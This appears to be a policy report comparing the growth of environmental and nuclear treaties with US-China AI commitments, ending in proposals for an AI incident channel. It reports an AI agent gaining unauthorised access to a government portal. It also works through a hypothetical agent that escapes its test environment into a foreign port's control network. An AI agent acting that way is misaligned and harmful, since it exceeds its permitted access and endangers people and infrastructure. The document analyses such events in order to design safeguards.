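The first framework convention of this kind dealt with acid rain. By the 1970s, sulphur from power stations in Britain and central Europe was killing fish in Swedish and Norwegian lakes. The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution of 1979 had members on both sides of the Cold War, partly because the Soviet Union wanted practical cooperation to follow the Helsinki Accords. It committed them only to try to reduce air pollution as far as possible. Its most useful part was a network of monitoring stations, which let scientists estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on its neighbours.

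West Germany opposed firm limits until 1982, when it changed sides after foresters reported widespread damage to its own trees. In a 1985 protocol, about twenty countries agreed to cut sulphur by at least 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. The Soviet Union joined because countries could reduce either their total emissions or the amount that crossed their borders, and the prevailing winds carried most Soviet sulphur east, away from Europe.

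Later protocols covered nitrogen oxides, heavy metals, persistent poisons such as DDT, and the vapours that help form smog. In 1994 the members replaced the uniform cut in sulphur with a separate target for each country, based on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb. Britain, which had rejected the 30 percent cut in 1985, signed the 1994 protocol and accepted a much larger one. European sulphur emissions have fallen by more than 80 percent since 1980.

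The treaty grew, but it is uncertain how much of the fall in emissions it caused. The political scientist Marc Levy concluded in the early 1990s that most countries that signed the 1985 protocol had already decided to make such cuts, though he thought the publicity pushed some laggards to do more. In 2005 Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found that members cut more than non-members, but they detected no effect from the protocol itself, because the countries keenest to cut were the ones that joined. Britain's cuts owed much to a 1988 European Community law and to its switch from coal to gas. So the rules became stricter from one protocol to the next, but the treaty's depth, measured against what governments would have done anyway, may have grown much less.

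### Climate: a framework that grew and shrank

Diplomats copied the ozone design for climate change. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 sets no binding targets or timetables but requires frequent meetings. At the first meeting, in Berlin in 1995, the United States resisted binding targets but agreed to negotiate stronger commitments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels. It came five years after the convention, compared with two years for the ozone protocol.

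The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States, the largest emitter when it was negotiated. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets, and five months before the Kyoto conference the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted them. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level, and in December 2011 it announced that it was leaving. Its environment minister said that staying would mean spending billions of dollars on emission credits from abroad. Japan and Russia remained parties but refused targets for the second round, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that round entered into force on 31 December 2020, the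 day the round ended.

Every country that remained bound by a target in the first round of the Kyoto Protocol, from 2008 to 2012, met it, some by buying credits. Several were former communist states whose emissions had already fallen when their heavy industry collapsed in the 1990s. As with the whaling treaties, high compliance is weak evidence that the agreement was strong.

Sunstein contrasts the costs and benefits the United States expected from Kyoto with those it expected from the ozone agreement. It expected to lose from Kyoto even if every other country complied. The whole economy also depends on burning coal, oil and gas, whereas only a few dozen firms made CFCs, and they could soon make something else. Kyoto had no ban on trade with outsiders to make joining more attractive to a reluctant state.

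The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country writes for itself. Every five years, each country submits a new pledge, which is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Countries must report on their progress but face no penalty for missing their pledges. Paris is much broader than Kyoto because almost every country has a pledge, but its binding obligations are weaker.

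The weaker agreement may have coincided with more progress. When governments adopted it, the United Nations projected warming of 3 to 3.5°C by 2100 under the policies of the time. In its October 2026 report, the UN projected 2.8°C on the present path and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges (ABC News, *UN projections say world is losing ground*, 2026). Both are far above the agreement's goal of staying below 2°C. Solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in those years, which would have cut emissions under any treaty, although the pledges probably helped create the market for them.

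The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. This time it is also leaving the 1992 climate convention, on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it will leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so leaving the convention makes it harder for the United States to return, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) explains.

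These exits fit poorly with the view that agreements last because they demand little. The 1992 convention requires almost nothing of the United States beyond reports, meetings and some contributions, yet the US government is abandoning it. American delegates were still taking part in the Montreal Protocol's meeting in November 2025, although that treaty requires far more. The US government objects to the purpose of the climate convention, however small its demands.

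The other members have so far stayed, but they still need consensus to act together. In November 2026 the yearly climate summit, in Antalya, failed to produce its main agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a proposed text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The summit did adopt many smaller decisions. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed a voluntary target of getting 35 percent of their final energy use from electricity by 2035.

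### The nuclear test bans

A partial agreement might also make a fuller one less likely. The standard example is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would begin talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. By August they had signed a partial ban. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the New START talks for the United States, notes in her short history *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that fallout had made the negotiations popular. People had learned that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was getting into children's milk.

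The partial ban removed most of the fallout, but testing continued underground. Of roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history, about 1,500 took place underground, most of them after 1963. The historian Paul Boyer argued in 1984 that the treaty helped to end a decade of American activism against nuclear weapons, because it dealt with the part of the problem that people could see and fear at home. The treaty also strengthened the supporters of testing. To win over the military chiefs and the Senate, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the weapons laboratories came to depend on it. Some later steps were similarly limited. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, which still allowed most of the testing they wanted to do.

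Defenders of the 1963 treaty reply that a complete ban was not possible that summer. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Even if Kennedy had accepted three, a full ban would probably not have won the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate. In 1962 the Soviet Union had also rejected an American and British offer of either a full ban with inspections or a partial ban without them. Public pressure had not been enough before, either. The three powers stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a full ban, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed.

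The reply is convincing about 1963, although Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, later regretted missing the chance for a full ban. It is less convincing about later years. The treaty's stated aim was to end all tests, but pursuing that aim depended on the governments that were testing. The treaty's amendment rule lets a third of the parties demand a conference, but any change needs the consent of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia). In January 1991 a group of non-nuclear states used the rule to try to turn the partial ban into a full one. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and the conference ended without it.

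The end of the Cold War moved the governments toward a full ban. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the US Congress imposed a pause on American tests in 1992, and formal talks on a full ban began in 1994. Seismologists had also become much better at telling explosions from earthquakes, so the old dispute over inspections mattered less. The negotiating conference in Geneva required consensus, which India blocked. In September 1996, supporters took the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly instead, which adopted it by a vote. Clinton signed it with the pen that Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

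The test ban treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Its drafters wanted to make sure it included every country that might build a bomb, but the rule lets any one of the 44 block it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not even signed. By contrast, the Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications, from any countries.

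In practice the ban mostly works. Only North Korea has openly tested a weapon since 1998, and the monitoring stations operate, though *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that money is short. Small states continue to join, most recently Tonga in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026). But the restraint is fragile. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened late in 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

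The partial ban preceded a full one by 33 years, and it is hard to show that the first ban either caused or delayed the second. The partial ban probably reduced the pressure for a full one for a few years. It also prevented a great deal of radioactive fallout, which a failed attempt at a full ban would not have done.

### What led from a first step to a second

Some conditions recur across these histories, and others appear in only one.

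| Condition | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Countries can go further without everyone's consent | Ozone adjustments and the 1985 sulphur protocol; vetoes held back both test bans | Several cases |
| A powerful state finds that the problem harms it at home | The United States on ozone, West Germany on acid rain | Several cases |
| Substitutes are affordable | CFCs, HFCs, sulphur; missing for most of the climate talks | Several cases |
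| Checking becomes easier | Seismology before the full test ban, satellites before the 1972 missile freeze | Several cases, all in arms control |
| The harm that alarmed people outlasts the first step | Ozone hole and acid rain continued; fallout mostly ended | Several cases, but only one of a stall |
| Members restrict trade with outsiders | Ozone | One case |
| Richer members pay the costs of poorer ones | Ozone; climate funds have been much less successful | One case |

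The table omits regular meetings because all three framework conventions held them, so they can't explain the differences. The climate meetings were the largest and most frequent. Meetings seem to help when something else has changed, because governments can then act within a year or two instead of starting new talks.

The sample is also biased towards success, because the ozone treaty became famous because it grew. Many framework treaties have grown little. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003, for example, has produced only one protocol, on smuggling. Hardly anyone studies the framework treaties that produced no protocols, so the sample can't show how often a first agreement leads to a second.

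Most members of the environmental treaties were not rivals, either. Small agreements between Washington and Moscow have grown mainly by covering more of the same activity. The launch notices expanded this way in 1988 and the naval rules in 1973, but neither became a limit on weapons.

Limits on nuclear weapons grew out of earlier limits. The 1972 freeze on launchers let the United States and the Soviet Union keep adding warheads, but after two more decades of talks, START cut deployed warheads from about 12,000 to 6,000 on each side, by Gottemoeller's figures. A 2002 treaty brought them down to about 2,200, and New START went lower still. Each agreement supplied definitions and counting rules for the next and, from START onwards, experience with inspections. When New START expired, the United States and Russia had no binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since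 START entered into force in 1994.

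## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed on far less about AI than Washington and Moscow did about missiles. They have affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and promised a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also describe an understanding about human involvement in other military decisions. None of this is a treaty. Each government has usually published its own account, and comparing the two is the best way to see how much they agreed on.

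### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks mainly as a way to manage security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese side seemed to treat them more as part of stabilising the whole relationship, much like the two countries' earlier talks on climate.

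The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. There was no second round of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the make-up of the delegations for the stalled talks and want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. That may help, but experts could not have resolved the dispute over restrictions.

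Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in similar terms. The statement changed little for the United States, which had already made the same promise in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. It mattered more as a Chinese commitment, because American officials had publicly asked China for one that May. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay and runner-up for the Jimmy Carter Prize, calls the accord brief and non-binding, but argues that Washington and Beijing had not achieved as much on any other shared problem in 15 years. That is too generous, since their joint announcement of climate targets in 2014 helped make the Paris Agreement possible.

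### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This time trade officials took the lead. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a line of communication rather than anything like a treaty.

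The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. Beijing has asked for looser controls more consistently than for anything else. Leaving them out kept the proposal narrow and made quick agreement easier, but it also meant that China would gain only the channel itself by joining.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan session as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, and it explains why the announcements after Xi's state visit to Washington refer to the "next" exchange.

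The White House published its version late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both in English. The two versions match closely but not completely.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
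| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But the same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording and that all parties could keep discussing the matter, according to a statement reprinted by China Military Online. The Chinese documents still use "artificial intelligence".

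The difference in terms could matter if the two governments ever write rules. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a rule about superintelligence might cover nothing that exists today, while a rule about AI could cover everything from spam filters to weapons. The White House plainly means AI in the broad sense, so for now the two sides differ only over the name, and each has sensibly kept its own. But neither has published a definition.

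China's official list of the summit's results also mentions a separate memorandum on preventing military crises between the two countries, which they promised to sign as soon as possible. Wang Zichen, an analyst in Beijing, said in an Associated Press report that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the new stability more durable.

### What the September texts leave out

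The agreed wording, as published, refers only to "incidents" and does not define them. Bessent's proposal had at least specified events that touch national security. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. If a similar agent got into a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing would presumably want to hear that it was an accident. It is much less clear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing if the agent had broken into an American company, or if criminals had used an American model to attack a Chinese bank. The United States reportedly wanted the talks to cover AI-directed cyberattacks, which would include deliberate attacks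 as well as accidents, and a government is unlikely to report its own attacks.

Neither government has publicly named the office that will send or receive messages. The Treasury and China's trade officials negotiated the channel, but a warning about a runaway system would probably have to reach security agencies within hours. The published texts set no deadline for sending or answering a notice. The 1988 American-Soviet launch agreement covered all of these points, though it was very short. The AI channel may have unpublished rules on some of them, and the two governments had only a few days to agree on it before the summit ended. Still, China has taken hours or days to answer American calls in past crises, even on lines with clearer rules.

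### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent described a larger agenda to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private group in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

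The September texts do not mention testing, so this was an American expectation rather than a joint commitment. Chinese officials have instead been asking for talks on global rules. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on 23 October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Trump opposes global rules. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) notes that China has not publicly set out its aims for the renewed dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose much of the agenda.

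The days before the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November were tense. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The same day, China's foreign ministry responded to an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. A spokesperson said nobody should form closed and exclusive groups or draw ideological lines over AI, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

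On American television the next day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
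- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are very different promises. Read literally, the first would apply to the automatic guns that already defend warships against missiles, which can fire without waiting for an order. It would also go further than Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, which requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The third would change almost nothing, because no government launches a major operation without any human taking part.

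China does not appear to have confirmed any of the three. According to Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen coordination, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military operations. The only joint decision it records is to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. On 20 November, Trump went further than Bessent, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Xinhua's account does not include that either.

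The leaders may well have said something close to what Bessent reported, since China had accepted a similar principle in Lima for nuclear weapons. But when only one side describes an understanding, the other can easily back out of it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

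It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither his interview nor Xinhua's account mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, but neither government is known to have put AI on the agenda.

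### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

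The conference is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The United States, China and Russia are all parties. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that a ban might cover few real ones. For example, its definition includes only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started.

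These talks have a deadline and regular meetings, which the Shenzhen understanding lacks. Their target date is similar to the one in the ozone talks of 1985, when delegates set a date for a protocol before they knew what it would say. But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block the result, as India blocked the test ban treaty in Geneva in 1996. The rules would also apply to weapons that the United States, China and Russia are all building, so they would require their main parties to give up much more than the bilateral commitments do.

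### Rating the commitments

The table shows how each commitment rates on the four proposed causes of survival. The ratings are judgements, and those for the testing exchange and the Shenzhen understanding are based mainly on Bessent's descriptions.

| Commitment | Cost | Self-interest | Ritual | Verification | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Very low | Strong for both | None | None | Lasts as a statement; outsiders can't tell if both keep it |
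| AI dialogue, 2026 | Very low | Moderate, and different for each | One promised date | Not needed | Continues while relations are good |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Low until there is something to report | Strong only if the harm could cross borders | None announced | None | Stays open; used selectively |
| Exchange of testing methods, expected | Moderate, since methods may reveal capabilities | Possibly strong | None yet | Partial: each can try out the other's methods | Uncertain to start |
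| Humans in major military operations, 2026 | Very low or high, depending on the version | Strong for the weakest version | None | None | Lasts only if it stays vague |

The Lima statement is the most likely of the five to last. Neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war, and each gains from the other's restraint. A government that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack might still be tempted to automate more of its nuclear response, and its rival would probably not find out. The statement may therefore remain in place even after a government stops following it.

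The AI dialogue has the same weakness as the American-Chinese maritime talks, which required little of either country but still stopped when China wanted to protest. The climate talks are a more worrying precedent if Geopolitechs is right that China sees the AI dialogue in the same way, because suspending them was one of eight measures China took after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. At Shenzhen, Xi again told Trump that the American handling of Taiwan could upset the whole relationship. A trade dispute could also disrupt the AI dialogue, which began under the trade consultations. The truce that supports those consultations was extended in September by only two months.

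A report through the incident channel can reveal more than a missile notice does. A country that tests a missile knows that the other side's satellites will see it, so a notice gives little away. An accident inside an AI company may be invisible from abroad, and reporting it would reveal a failure and perhaps a capability. Each government would therefore have good reason to report an incident that the other was likely to detect and might mistake for an attack, but little reason to report others. Even that limited use would be valuable in a crisis, though a lack of reports would not show that there had been no accidents.

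No crisis has yet tested any of these commitments. The closest they came to a test was in the week of the Shenzhen summit, when the leaders met despite new chip restrictions. Both wanted the summit to succeed, so their meeting is weak evidence of how the dialogue or the channel would fare without that shared interest.

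## Which AI commitments should come first, and in what order?

Washington and Beijing have promised to tell each other about AI incidents, but neither has published rules for doing so or settled what should come next. Researchers and former officials have proposed many steps, from signals for uncrewed ships to verified limits on the most powerful models. Most fall into seven categories.

### Seven candidates

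The table rates each candidate commitment by its cost, what a government gains from carrying it out even if its rival does not, how much it depends on verification, and how easily a quarrel could stop it. The ratings are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Commitment | Cost | Benefit to a side acting alone | Need for verification | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Low | High if the rival might mistake the incident for an attack | Low in those cases | Moderate |
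| Signals and conduct rules for autonomous craft | Low to moderate | Some: it loses fewer craft | Low, since each side watches the other | High |
| Exchange of testing methods | Low to moderate | High: it can test its own models better | Low | Moderate |
| Promises on human control | Very low | High for nuclear weapons, less clear for others | Low for nuclear weapons, high for others | Low |
| Joint action against misuse by third parties | Moderate | High | Low | High |
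| Reports of large training runs | Moderate | Low: it gives information away | High | High |
| Verified limits | High | None, and possibly a loss | Very high | Very high |

A government that learns a better way to test models can use it at home whatever its rival does. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with testing methods. He compares the tests to crash tests for cars, except that developers keep updating models after release and users discover new abilities in them. The two sides could explain how they organise "red teams", the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. He would have them withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology and the prompts that extract sensitive data from models.

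MacCarthy and Schonander also favour testing, but without bargaining. Each side would describe what it does, and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development and, more modestly, American capabilities. Without bargaining, neither government has much to withhold, but the process can't commit either one to anything it would rather not do.

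The Asia Society paper suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for an early exchange, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants weapons of these kinds to spread to third parties. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss, since Washington accuses China of targeting American infrastructure. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for weapons risks since April 2024 and have helped build filters against those risks. But they did the testing in a Top Secret setting, so officials could probably share only part of what they learned.

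Joint action against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has support in both China and the United States. Tsinghua CISS lists this misuse among the risks that the renewed dialogue could address. Its experts have held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, according to Tech Policy Press. The two governments also set up a hotline on cybercrime in 2016. But cooperation against crime has been easy to suspend in past quarrels. When China retaliated for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it suspended work with the United States on drugs and cross-border crime as well as the military talks.

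Promises on human control require governments to give up the least. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its 2024 promise on nuclear weapons conditional on the other's. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, would add promises about conduct, such as not using cyberweapons against the other side's nuclear command systems, hospitals or power grids. These would be more useful but harder to check, because a government can plant malicious software years before using it.

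Reporting a training run, the long computation that produces a model, is much less like announcing a missile test than it sounds, because a run takes place inside a data centre and may leave no clear sign of its purpose. The American government also could not easily promise to report runs. When Ruhl proposed notices of large runs in 2024, American companies had to report theirs to the government under an executive order by President Biden, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 invites but does not require developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

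### Three designs for an incident channel

Both governments have already agreed to set up an incident channel, and three published proposals describe how one might work.

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published by the American legal and security site Lawfare, Ruhl (2024) takes two Cold War agreements as models, the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. In the second, Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at once about an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, offers provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research institute. Elmgren and Sarah Godek wrote the institute's plan for a standing dialogue.

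| | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | A hotline for crises | Voluntary notices and routine technical contact | A standing dialogue, with notices as one of its four functions |
| Who uses it | Leaders and senior officials | Civilian agencies | Officials, with military and industry subgroups |
| Military incidents | Included | Not the main purpose | Existing defence channels, adapted for AI |
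| Existing lines | Could carry AI messages | Poorly suited | Kept for military AI |
| Advance notices | Training runs and new military systems | None proposed | None proposed |

The most important disagreement is over whether the military should host the line. Ruhl imagines an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and an American officer who needs to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they think military contacts are more vulnerable to political shocks. The events of 2022 only partly support them, since China suspended climate talks and police cooperation as well as military contacts. The better reason for a separate civilian line is that a message about runaway software needs a technical expert at each end, while a message about a drone needs someone who can reach the nearest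 ship. The two lines should be able to pass messages to each other, because officials may not know at first which kind of incident they have.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment and into the control network of a Chinese port. The cranes stop, and the port's engineers see what looks like an American attack.

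**Triggers.** Someone first has to decide that the event is serious enough to report. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The port probably qualifies. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is less clear, because it may not have harmed anyone yet.

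Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that existing laws can depend on harm the developer may never see. The Californian law they examined counts a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They prefer the World Health Organization's approach, which requires members to report even a single case of smallpox. Their framework has eight criteria, and three kinds of event trigger it without any confirmed harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system.

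Of the ten cases tested against the criteria, five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no action. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, so the criteria may still exclude some near misses that matter. Because the same people wrote the criteria and ran the test, the results are better evidence of gaps than of reliability.

A sensible list for Washington and Beijing would contain those three events and a fourth, an AI system entering the other country's networks without permission. It should leave out slow harms. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That is serious, but an urgent message to Beijing would not help.

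The company now has to reach an official who can contact China. On the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs the American end of the missile-notice centre, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing office. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Each pair combines diplomatic authority with technical knowledge, which are held by separate offices in both countries, according to the Asia Society paper. But CAISI's position is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

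The existing defence telephone link would be too slow for the port, because officials must arrange a call 48 hours ahead. Domestic rules also allow a day or more for reporting. In the European Union, an organisation using a high-risk AI system must tell its provider about a serious incident within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the reports go to the state rather than the federal government.

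A workable rule might require a government to send a first notice through the channel within an hour of learning of an incident, the other government to confirm receipt within minutes, and updates to follow at least once a day. The slowest step would then be companies reporting incidents to their governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists dedicated channels for reporting incidents among the measures that Chinese companies and authorities could still set up. Elmgren and Koh admit that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and argue against waiting for it to improve. They are right, since the channel and domestic reporting can develop together, but at first governments could share only what they happened to know.

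**Content of the notice.** Elmgren and Koh would build a standard form from existing work, including the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. They would keep the channel to technical facts and exclude any discussion of who was to blame. The nuclear accident convention of 1986, which both countries have joined, is another model. Governments negotiated it within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. It covers accidents whose radiation may cross a border, and asks for the time, place, likely cause and expected spread. For the port, the first notice might contain:

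- when the agent escaped, and which systems it has entered or may enter
- a statement that the American government did not order its actions
- technical signs by which Chinese engineers can recognise it, and ways to shut it out
- what the company is doing to stop it
- a named official to contact, and the time of the next update

A government could falsely describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The technical signs in the notice discourage this because they help the victim end the attack. They also give the port a reason to read the notice even if Beijing doubts the rest of it.

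**Test messages.** Operators could exchange a short message every day and rehearse an invented incident twice a year. If one side stopped answering, the other would learn this before an emergency. Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges of ordinary technical information to keep the staff in practice. Speakers at a workshop of the American standards agency, NIST (2026), treated this continuous sharing as a separate activity from reporting an incident. Separating the two would also keep a dispute over one from delaying the other.

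The channel needs institutional protection from politics. It could renew automatically, require a year's notice to end, and keep a schedule separate from the trade consultations that produced it. Elmgren and Koh think the best safeguard is for both governments to fear the same incidents to a similar degree, because then neither can demand concessions for taking part.

The notices need protection too. If Washington cited a Chinese notice to justify new chip restrictions, China would probably stop sending them. Both governments could promise not to publish notices, use them in trade or sanctions cases, or treat them as admissions of liability. Aviation investigators follow a similar principle when they study near misses without assigning blame. The promise could cover only the notice itself, not the incident it reports. If people had died at the port, Beijing would be unlikely to stay silent,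 and the company might have to answer in court for what its agent did.

### Copying the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Several proposals would adapt the 1972 naval agreement to autonomous systems. Ruhl reports that the National Security Commission on AI, a panel that advised the US Congress, suggested an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", and that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, developed the idea further. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing competition between the United States and China.

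Much of it would suit uncrewed ships and aircraft. They could keep clear of formations, avoid simulated attacks and broadcast standard signals, including one to show whether a human is controlling them. Each side could see most breaches for itself, and navies could bring sensor recordings to a yearly review.

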